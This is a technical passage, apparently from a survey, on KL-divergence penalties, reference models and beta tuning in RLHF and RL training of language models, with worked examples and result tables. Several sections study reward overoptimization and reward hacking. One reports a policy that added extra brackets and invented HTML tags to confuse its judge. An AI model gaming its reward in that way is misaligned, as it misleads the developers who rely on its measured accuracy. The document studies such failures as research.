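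*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains what goes wrong when the KL estimate is a term in the loss. Changing the weights changes the KL divergence by changing both each answer's log ratio and how often the policy gives each answer. Differentiating the estimate captures only the change in log ratios. With k1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. With k2, the average gradient is correct, even though the estimate itself is biased. With k3, the average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results.

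The size of the error depends on how far the policy has drifted. The next table applies these formulas to the two-answer example. Each number is the rate at which the penalty, before multiplication by β, increases with the wrong answer's probability. Where the number is positive, the penalty pushes the policy back toward the reference policy's 0.4.

| Penalty | Wrong answer at 0.64 | Wrong answer at 0.99 |
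|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| k3 in the loss | 1.04 | 59.6 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.06 | −54.6 |

With k3 in the loss, the penalty's pull toward the reference policy is almost the right strength at first, but about 12 times too strong once the correct answer has nearly disappeared. This shifts the optimum: the probability of the correct answer settles at 0.11 instead of 0.01 at β = 0.1, and at 0.37 instead of 0.36 at β = 0.5. The stronger pull is also noisy because it comes almost entirely from rare samples of the correct answer, each with a very large gradient. With k3 in the reward, the penalty eventually pushes the policy away from the reference policy.

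Experiments on mathematics mostly agree. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with a reward for correct answers, and tried four values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every value. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative improvement from using k1 in the reward rather than k3 in the loss was 6% on math tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it hadn't trained on. Llama's was 16% on math and 4% on science.

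The difference is smaller when the policy stays close to its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8B Llama model on MATH and found that, at each level of KL divergence, using k3 in the loss gave nearly the same reward as using the correct gradient. They then trained an 8B model only to imitate a 70B model, so the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while k3 reduced it only a little.

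Another error arises when the answers come from a slightly older copy of the policy, as they usually do in large training runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO's penalty then needs an importance weight (the current policy's probability for the token divided by the older copy's), which GRPO omits. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, adds this weight to k3. Much like the table, it says that plain k3 gives unbounded weights to tokens that are far less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, and that the resulting noisy updates gradually degrade the model's samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*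 (2025) replaces k3 with k2, because the exponential in k3 becomes unstable over whole answers.

Even a corrected penalty in the loss usually treats each token separately, so it doesn't penalize an early token for leading the answer into a passage where the trained model and the reference model differ widely. Putting k1 in the reward instead counts that later difference against the early token.

Two runs with the same β can therefore be protected to quite different degrees. A paper that reports "a KL penalty of 0.05" without stating which estimator was used and where it was applied leaves out part of the method.

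### What a small KL divergence can hide

The penalty applies only to the training prompts. If none of them are mathematical, drift on mathematics isn't penalized, and if a few are, only those few counteract updates from the chat prompts that disturb the model's arithmetic. The reported average can also hide this drift. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are mathematical, with a KL divergence of 5 each, and the other 990 have a divergence of 0.05. The average is about 0.1, which doesn't reveal the large divergence on the mathematical prompts. Some prompt sets cover mathematics even more thinly, as Ouyang and colleagues' did.

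Penalizing drift on chat prompts may still limit drift on mathematics, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Shenfeld and colleagues' link between drift and forgetting supports this. But according to Lambert, they measured drift as KL(π_0 ‖ π), where π_0 is the original model and π is the trained one, while the usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π_0). A strong correlation across runs also doesn't limit how much any single run forgets.

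Accuracy can fall a lot even on a prompt that the penalty covers. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of answering correctly can differ between two policies by at most √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 allows any change. In the two-answer example, the divergence of 0.117 allows a change of up to 24.2 points, and the probability of the correct answer fell by 24.

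In a long solution, the change may be confined to a single token. In a 100-token solution to Natalia's problem, for example, the reference policy might give the final number as 72 with probability 0.9 and as 24 with probability 0.1, while the trained policy differs only in reversing these probabilities. The KL divergence for the whole answer is then 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76, which is under 0.02 per token. A mild change of style that added 0.02 at every token would produce a larger divergence, 2.0 in total, without changing the answer. At β = 0.05, which Ivison and colleagues used with their smaller reward models, the reversal becomes optimal once 24 scores 0.22 points higher than 72, which corresponds to raters preferring 24 just 55% of the time.

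The penalty also applies to corrections and errors alike. If the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, raising that to 0.8 gives a KL divergence of 0.092, and lowering it to 0.4 gives 0.081. The formula has no term for correctness, so developers need outside information to separate the two, such as an answer key that lets them restrict the penalty to correct answers.

### When the reward error has a heavy tail

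Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases, unlike the examples so far, no KL penalty is strong enough to limit how much score the policy can gain from the reward model's errors. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error and ask how often the error takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, and light-tailed otherwise. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

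The proof constructs such a policy, which behaves like the reference policy almost all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose scores above a threshold t have probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, a heavy tail. The new policy raises that probability to 1/t and otherwise keeps the old proportions. Answers with a score of at least t, given 1/t of the time, add about 1 or more to the average score whatever t is. The KL divergence, however, shrinks as t grows. With a light tail, where scores above t have probability e^(−t), it doesn't:

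| Threshold t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the true utility is light-tailed, it barely changes when the KL divergence is near zero. The reward can then grow without limit while the policy becomes no more useful than the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

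This threatens mathematics and code less directly than the name suggests. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so Pinsker's inequality applies, and a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 can't lose more than about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The training is wasted, but the policy keeps most of its accuracy in arithmetic. The polished 24 from the earlier examples does more harm, even though its scores are quite ordinary.

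If the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent, and the utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. This theorem doesn't apply directly to accuracy, which has an upper limit. The independence assumption is also strong, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice.

To see which case applies to real reward models, they examined two open ones. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. So did a 1.4B model's scores for random tokens, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35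 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer and more extreme ones may exist.

The theorem has other limits, most of which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. It proves that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, not that training finds them. They think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They consider the risk greater when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. A bounded reward removes the heavy tail, and the sigmoid shaping described in the previous section is one way to get it. Bounding the reward is a drawback where extreme values are real, as with profits from trading stocks, but not for math answers, which are either right or wrong.

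Light-tailed errors don't make the KL penalty sufficient, either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimization in reward models of the same general kind, which wouldn't have happened if the errors had been independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the quality of the answer, because the features that earn an undeserved score also make the answer worse. For example, a reward model that favours confident, tidy solutions has such errors if the policy can make a solution tidier by leaving out the step that adds April's 48 clips.

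## How strong should the KL penalty be for math and code?

No single β protects math and code in every run. The best value depends on how reliably the reward model scores the answers produced during training, and the same β can be a strict penalty in one training program and a loose one in another. The most direct evidence comes from runs in which researchers changed β and then tested arithmetic.

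### Lower β in the Tülu 2 runs

Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on Tülu 2 13B with KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.05. They used two reward models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on UltraFeedback. The lowest coefficient gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, but GSM8K accuracy fell as the coefficient decreased.

As β shrank, the average over all the benchmarks fell steeply with the 13B reward model but held up better with the 70B model, which gave its best average at a lower β. The team chose β = 0.05 for the 13B reward models and 0.0325 for the 70B ones.

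*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the next generation of these models, compares the same two values. An early Tülu 3 SFT model averaged 55.7 over its benchmarks. After PPO with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the average was 54.5 at β = 0.0325 and 55.5 at β = 0.05. The stronger penalty did better, but neither run improved on the SFT model, and a one-point difference between single runs could be chance. The report also gives only averages for a later PPO sweep of β from 0.01 to 0.05, so neither sweep shows how math and code accuracy changed.

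### Why the best β depends on the reward model

A small calculation shows why a better reward model can work with a weaker penalty. Suppose every problem is like the earlier two-answer example, in which the reference policy is right 60% of the time. On some problems the reward model scores the correct answer 0.5 higher, and on the rest it scores the wrong answer 0.5 higher. Using the formula for the optimal policy, accuracy after training is:

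| Problems on which the correct answer scores higher | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64.6% | 75.8% | 89.7% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 60.1% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 57.9% | 50.3% |

With the most accurate reward model, the weakest penalty works best. With the 60% model, the middle penalty is best, though the gain is small. When the reward model is no better than chance, any training lowers accuracy, and the drop is smallest with the strongest penalty.

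In a real run, the reward model may also become less accurate as the policy drifts, so a run can start in the top row of the table and end in the bottom one. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the answers that the reward model still scores reliably.

Ivison and colleagues' four reward models illustrate the difference. Two were trained on UltraFeedback alone, and two on a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons that included some math data. The next table shows GSM8K accuracy when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, followed by three scores after PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The SFT model itself scored 46.0 on GSM8K, 45.1 on coding and 5.0 on AlpacaEval 2.

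| Reward model | β in PPO | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K, PPO | Coding, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 0.05 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 0.0325 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 47.3 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 0.0325 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 46.1 | 31.6 |

All four PPO runs improved on the SFT model in both math and code, so at these settings the penalty was strong enough to prevent a net loss. But PPO with the 70B mixture reward model added only 5.5 points on GSM8K, even though that reward model was the best of the four at picking correct answers from the SFT model. The resulting policy also had by far the highest AlpacaEval 2 score. A KL coefficient of 0.0325 may have been too weak for this reward model, letting the policy drift into answers that the reward model scored inaccurately. Best-of-16 has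 a KL divergence of only about 1.8, so it tests the reward model on answers close to the SFT model's, where its scores are most likely to be right.

The 13B and 70B runs differ in β as well as in the reward model, so the table can't separate the two effects. Every GSM8K score is also a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems rather than the full 1,319. If so, each PPO score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the gap between the two 70B reward models is 13 problems.

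The training prompts matter too. When the PPO prompts came from the GSM8K training set, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy reached 62%.

A reward model's score on a standard test is a poor guide to choosing β. Of the four reward models, the 13B mixture model scored highest on RewardBench, a widely used test, but the policy trained with it had the lowest GSM8K accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied this more systematically in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the truth and used it to score policies trained with the other nine.

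On math prompts, a reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the quality of best-of-n answers, but only 0.15 with the quality of answers from PPO without a KL penalty. For code, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.53. Across all prompt types, the correlation for PPO rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 at β = 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at β = 0.1. Wen and colleagues think the penalty makes PPO more stable and keeps the policy closer to the starting model. They also found that training could collapse at β = 0.5. The study used only ten reward models, and it measured answer quality by another reward model's score, not by whether math answers were correct.

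### What an average hides

In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested β in DPO training on UltraFeedback. Raising β increased the mean score over 12 benchmarks, which included math and code, but lowered the scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade a model's answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale.

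The chat scores did not keep improving as β fell, however. With Qwen1.5-7B, DPO raised the MT-Bench score from the SFT model's 6.97 to 7.18 at β = 0.1, but lowered it to 6.25 at β = 0.001. A penalty that is too weak can therefore reduce chat quality as well as other abilities.

Lu and colleagues also searched for the best β between 0.00001 and 1 and compared the result with their default of 0.1. They don't give the winning values, but they do list math and code separately:

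| Model | Training | Math | Code | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Before DPO | 65.5 | 23.0 | 57.3 | 10.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | DPO, β = 0.1 | 69.3 | 22.1 | 58.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | DPO, tuned β | 67.4 | 23.0 | 58.5 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before DPO | 67.8 | 39.5 | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO, β = 0.1 | 68.3 | 39.3 | 58.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO, tuned β | 70.2 | 38.5 | 59.0 | 23.1 |

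For Qwen, tuning β changed the average by only 0.1, but math fell by 1.9 points and code rose by 0.9. For Llama, math rose by 1.9 and code fell by 0.8.

The average gives equal weight to seven categories, so math and code together make up less than a third of it. Llama's average rose by one point, and about 0.8 of that came from one category, a test of whether answers stay in a single language. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that the tuned β was better for reasoning in general.

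The math and code differences are uncertain. GSM8K accuracy fell from 58.8% to 56.2% for Qwen and rose from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama, while HumanEval moved by less than half a point for both. The math category also includes two sets cut down to 101 and 250 problems, which gives the category score a standard error of nearly 2 points. These results don't show that a tuned β helps math or harms code, but they do show that Lu and colleagues' higher average at a higher β can't be treated as a result for either.

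Math and code can also move apart at a fixed β. The final 8B model in *Tulu 3* went through length-normalised DPO, a variant that divides each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens, with β = 5. The comparisons came from GPT-4o's ratings of answers by several models. The percentages before and after were:

| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 |
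| HumanEval (pass@10) | 86.2 | 83.9 |
| HumanEval with extra tests (pass@10) | 81.4 | 78.6 |
| Average of the full suite | 60.1 | 64.4 |

The HumanEval drop is about four problems, and some of it may come from less varied attempts, since the score is pass@10. The 70B model also gained 2.4 points on GSM8K and 8.6 on MATH, and lost only half a point on HumanEval. Preference training at a well-chosen setting can evidently raise math accuracy substantially, but a developer who tuned β on the average score, or on math alone, could miss a small loss in code.

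### Is a penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues (2022) tested whether a KL penalty gives a better policy or only a less trained one. They ran PPO with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and scored the results with a gold reward model. At any given KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score was about the same for every penalty strength. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would.

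At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score. This can happen because, among all policies with the same KL divergence, the penalised optimum has the highest average proxy score. A penalty therefore pushes training to diverge from the reference model in ways that the reward model scores highly. In these runs the extra proxy score brought no measurable gain in gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. For this reason, Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in their other experiments.

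They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of the KL divergence, even when β is zero. In their runs, this limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

The limited GSM8K results are consistent with the gold-score result. In Ivison and colleagues' three-epoch run, longer training raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and eventually lowered GSM8K accuracy. Lowering β had the same two effects, as expected if a weaker penalty acts like longer training. But Ivison and colleagues compared runs with different values of β, not at equal KL divergence. A proper test would compare GSM8K accuracy at equal KL divergence, and its result could differ from the gold-score result.

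A KL penalty might protect math accuracy better than early stopping because it can counteract forgetting. Suppose updates on travel advice happen to make the policy more likely to answer 24 to Natalia's problem, though the correct answer is 72 and no reward favours 24. Stopping early does not undo drift that has already happened. If the training prompts include math problems, a KL penalty pushes the policy back toward 72. Two runs could therefore have the same total KL divergence but different accuracy in arithmetic, and a gold score for general instructions might not reflect the difference.

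*Tulu 3* has a small comparison of penalty strength and training length. All the DPO runs below used the length-normalised version on UltraFeedback, starting from the early SFT model:

| β | Epochs | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 55.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 46.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.2 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 57.3 |
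| 5 | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.1 |

Over three epochs, raising β from 2 to 15 brought the score back to the SFT model's level but not above it. Training for one epoch at β = 5 gave the best result. Shorter training seems to have worked better than a stronger penalty, although the three-epoch score was still rising at β = 15, so a higher β might have reached the same peak. Each result is also an average score from a single DPO run, whereas Gao and colleagues studied PPO.

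Even if a KL penalty and early stopping lead to equally good policies, the penalty has a practical advantage. If it is strong enough, the score levels off before accuracy falls, so the developer doesn't have to catch the peak at exactly the right checkpoint. But finding the right strength takes several runs, while early stopping takes one run with regular tests.

### Why β doesn't carry over between papers

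Published values of β seem to contradict each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 did best in human ratings, while 0 and 2 both did poorly. But 0.01 was the low end of the range Ivison and colleagues tested, and their 13B reward model did badly there. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot runs and chose 0.01. But Lu and colleagues, also training on UltraFeedback, found that their benchmark average fell when β was below 0.1.

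The scale of the reward is part of the explanation, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Without a penalty, the scale hardly matters, because Adam, the usual optimizer, adjusts for the overall size of the updates. But with a penalty, the scale changes the balance between reward and drift, which Adam can't correct for.

Some PPO programs rescale reward scores to a standard range, but Ivison and colleagues didn't. They note that reward models can have very different output ranges, though they found their PPO runs fairly robust to this. The difference in scale is still a second possible explanation for why the 70B reward model did better at a lower β. If its scores were closer together than the 13B model's, the same β would have restrained the policy more, so the 70B run would have needed a lower β to get the same amount of training. Reward scales can differ by a factor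 of ten even within one project. *Tulu 3* gives 10 points for a correct answer in its runs with verifiable rewards, so a β of 0.05 there is equivalent to 0.005 with a reward of 1.

How strict a given β is also depends on the KL estimator and on whether the penalty is part of the reward or the loss, but dividing by length makes a much bigger difference. In length-normalised DPO, a β of 5 acts like an ordinary DPO β of 0.02 on answers of 250 tokens, and like 0.1 on answers of 50 tokens. So the β of 5 in *Tulu 3* is not 500 times as strict as Ivison and colleagues' 0.01, and the two are quite close for long answers.

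Training length is the other large influence. In the *Tulu 3* table, three runs with β = 5 had average scores between 53.4 and 57.3, depending on the number of epochs and the learning rate. That spread is wider than the difference between β = 5 and β = 15 over three epochs. A short run may end long before the policy reaches the optimum for its β. The penalty will then have had little effect, and a β that looked safe may fail in a longer run.

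KL divergence at the tested checkpoint is more useful than β for comparing runs that use the same algorithm, provided it is measured on the same kind of prompts. It is less suitable for comparing different algorithms, because RL typically diverges much further from the reference model than best-of-n does for the same gain.

A developer who takes a β value from a paper should use it as a starting point for a search. They should run the search with the reward model and training length planned for the final run, and test math and code accuracy separately at each value.

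## Which model should the policy be anchored to?

To protect math and code, the safest anchor is a fixed model that is already good at both, with a penalty that covers math and code prompts. References that move along with the policy have improved chat and summarization scores in several experiments, but they set no firm limit on total drift. The main choices are:

| Reference | What the penalty preserves | Drift it allows |
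|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Skills learned from web text, but also the habit of continuing a prompt instead of answering it | Limited by β |
| SFT model | Worked solutions, answer format and coding style, along with the SFT model's mistakes | Limited by β |
| Moving average of the policy | The policy's recent habits | Limited over a short stretch, not in total |
| Periodic reset to the current policy | The policy's habits at the last reset | Limited between resets, not in total |
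| None | Nothing | Limited only by the size and number of updates |

### Fixed references

Under the formula for the optimal policy, two answers with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. Suppose the reference is an SFT model whose programs check for an empty list 70% of the time, and the reward model's scores are unrelated to that check. The optimal policy's programs will then also include the check 70% of the time. Mistakes that don't affect the scores will likewise remain as frequent as they were in the reference model.

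A pretrained model may be as capable of arithmetic as the SFT model but use that ability less often. For example, it might answer Natalia's problem 30% of the time and otherwise write another word problem. If the reward model scores any answer 3 points higher than a new problem, the optimal policy with this pretrained model as reference answers more than 99% of the time at β = 0.5, but only 66% of the time at β = 2. A penalty large enough to protect against reward errors could therefore bring back behavior that SFT had removed. A pretrained reference makes more sense if SFT damaged the model's math, and Ouyang and colleagues tested one in experiments covered in the next section.

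### How resets let drift build up

Some developers periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. The penalty then measures drift only since the last reset.

In the earlier two-answer example, the SFT model is right 60% of the time and the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.5 higher. Suppose training reaches the optimum for β = 2, resets the reference and starts again. Each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.5/2), or about 1.28:

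| Rounds | Correct answers | KL from the current reference | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 17% | 0.005 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.0003 | 0.86 |

The measured KL divergence never exceeds 0.008, and the 20 values add up to only about 0.07, but the policy has almost stopped giving the correct answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that k rounds at a coefficient of β have the same optimum as one run at β/k, so 20 rounds at β = 2 are equivalent to a single run at β = 0.1. Developers who use resets should therefore also record the KL divergence from the original model.

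Resets also make accidental damage permanent. If unrelated updates have lowered the probability of the answer 72 from 80% to 78%, a reset makes 78% the new target.

A moving average does the same thing gradually. If the reference moves a fraction a of the way toward the policy's weights at every step, it trails a steadily moving policy by (1 − a)/a steps, which is 99 steps for a = 0.01 and one step for a = 0.5. WARP, covered in the section on weight averaging, also uses a moving average as its anchor.

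### Results with moving references

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) added both kinds of moving reference to DPO and called the result TR-DPO. Ordinary DPO updates weaken as the policy's odds of producing the chosen answer over the rejected one move away from the reference's odds. When the reference catches up with the policy, the updates return to their starting strength, so training keeps separating the two answers.

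On Llama 3 8B, TR-DPO raised the win rate on a GPT-4-judged chat benchmark by up to 9.5 points over DPO. In tests with a smaller model, it also got better ratings than DPO at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The best averaging fractions were around 0.5 to 0.6, which keeps the reference only about one step behind the policy. But when Ackermann and colleagues tried TR-DPO on summarization, it scored within two points of DPO on all four models, higher on two and lower on two. These results cover only chat and summarization, so they don't show how TR-DPO affects arithmetic.

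Reference model resets have been used in training with verifiable rewards on math and code. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a very small KL coefficient of 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team reset the reference model and the optimizer's stored state. One reset came after a sharp drop in a coding score, which then recovered. By the end of the run, accuracy had improved by 14.7% on math benchmarks and 13.9% on coding.

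The run doesn't separate the effect of a new reference from that of a fresh optimizer, and later stages also changed the training data, the reward and the number of samples. The reward came from automated checks, so there was no chat reward model to mislead the policy after each reset.

The usual explanation for this benefit is that the penalty from a fixed reference grows until it outweighs the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives this as the reason for resets in ProRL, NVIDIA's method for prolonged training. If this were the only reason, lowering β should work just as well.

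### Flat regions and gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues tested that prediction on summarization, using a larger reward model's score as a proxy for true quality. For three of four models, policies trained with resets beat the original summaries more often than policies trained with a fixed reference did. For the smallest Pythia model, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. Neither a lower fixed β nor a β that shrank on the schedule implied by the β/k rule matched the resets. Policies trained with and without resets reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was higher with resets.

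Their explanation is that resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its weights barely change the reward. In each round, the reward first climbed quickly and the gradient grew large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model predicted preferences between the policy's answers more accurately. The next round therefore started where the reward model was more reliable.

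According to the theory, if true quality changes smoothly, a large difference in score between two similar answers must be an error. Suppose the true qualities of similar answers differ by at most 0.5, but 10% of all pairs are similar answers that the reward model scores more than 2 points apart. The reward model's average prediction loss is then at least 2(σ(2) − σ(0.5))² × 0.1, or about 0.013, above the best possible. A policy in a flat region should produce fewer such pairs.

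This argument fits arithmetic poorly, because changing one digit of the answer can make a correct solution wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and the possibility that the reward is wrong in flat regions. Flatness offers no protection if a reward model scores a wrong answer of 24 above the correct 72 in every wording.

The benefit of resets also depended on the task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model and worse for two. The team then tried to reach flat regions directly with gradient regularization, which subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective. At each update, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and computes it again. The difference between the two gradients gives the direction in which to change the weights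 to make the gradient smaller. Gradient regularization uses no reference model, and it beat both the KL penalty and resets on AlpacaFarm for all three model sizes.

The math experiments compared gradient regularization with a KL penalty and with no penalty, but did not include resets. The team trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with rewards for correct format plus a correctness score. That score came from either an answer-checking program or a 1.5B judge that could see the right answer. GSM8K accuracy (%) was:

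| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to add extra brackets and invented HTML tags that confused the judge, and the larger model lost almost all its measured accuracy. The KL penalty prevented most of that collapse, and gradient regularization did better. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team tuned neither penalty's strength for math and used a higher learning rate with gradient regularization. The starting score of 3% probably reflects the answer format more than the model's arithmetic, since Wang measured 33% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

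With an answer-checking reward, gradient regularization raised a 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH from 46.3% to 57.6%, while training without a penalty reached 54.8%. On the hardest fifth of problem categories, accuracy without a penalty peaked early and fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while accuracy with regularization rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. These differences are small, but they suggest that training without a penalty neglected hard problems.

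### Two references in one penalty

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses both the starting model and the current policy as references. PPO already has a KL penalty toward the starting model and a limit on the size of each update. He, Qu and colleagues argue that these restrictions conflict as training proceeds, because the current policy moves away from the starting model and the region close to both shrinks. That region can then exclude better policies.

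They replace the two restrictions with one objective, where π₀ is the starting model, π_t is the current policy and A is an answer's advantage (its score minus the average score for that prompt):

average of A − β × [α KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t)]

The two penalties combine into a single penalty that pulls the policy toward a blend of π₀ and π_t, proportional to π₀^α × π_t^(1−α). The method, DAR, samples answers from the current policy and raises each answer's log probability, weighted by (π₀/π_t)^α × e^(A/β) up to a cap. At α = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start gets 0.63 of the weight it would otherwise have.

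The objective also determines where drift stops. Once the policy settles, π equals π_t, and the formula for the optimum reduces to π₀ × exp(A/(αβ)), rescaled to add up to 1. DAR therefore has the same resting point as an ordinary penalty toward the starting model with a coefficient of αβ, which is only 0.005 at α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. At α = 0 there is no resting point, just as with endless resets. In He and colleagues' test of α = 0, the policy wrote needlessly long answers, and 8% of them had no proper ending.

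This weakens the claim of a conflict. A limit on step size slows PPO down, but it doesn't change the optimum that the KL penalty sets. Some of DAR's advantage may come from a weaker total penalty.

Averaged over summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR's answers beat the starting model's 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. DAR also reached higher rewards at a given KL divergence, but He and colleagues measured its divergence from the blended reference rather than from the starting model alone. At α = 0.1, this measure gives drift from the starting model a weight of only one tenth. Their main experiments measured chat and summarization quality, so they don't show how DAR affects math or code accuracy.

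### Averaging the two models' outputs

*LAPO* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) builds the reference model into the policy by averaging the logits of a frozen SFT model and a trainable model at every token. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. Averaging them with equal weights is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling. The mixed policy generates the answers during training, and a version of GRPO without a KL penalty updates only the trainable model.

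With this kind of average, either model can nearly rule out an output by giving it a very low probability. Suppose the trained model would end its solution without the required answer box 90% of the time, while the SFT model would do so 2% of the time. Averaging the probabilities gives 46%, but averaging the logits gives 30%. In one of Gan and Zhu's examples, the task was to find the radius of a circle. The SFT model made an algebra mistake and boxed 6, while the trained model correctly worked out 5 but never boxed it. The mixed policy used the right algebra and boxed 5.

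On MATH, the mixed policy's accuracy was 7–15% higher than that of GRPO with a KL penalty, across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The gains on a set of Chinese school problems and on MMLU were 2–5%. A separate test on 200 MATH problems also scored the trained model on its own:

| Model size | SFT model | Trained model alone | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 39.5% | 53.0% | 67.5% |
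| 3B | 59.0% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| 7B | 68.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |

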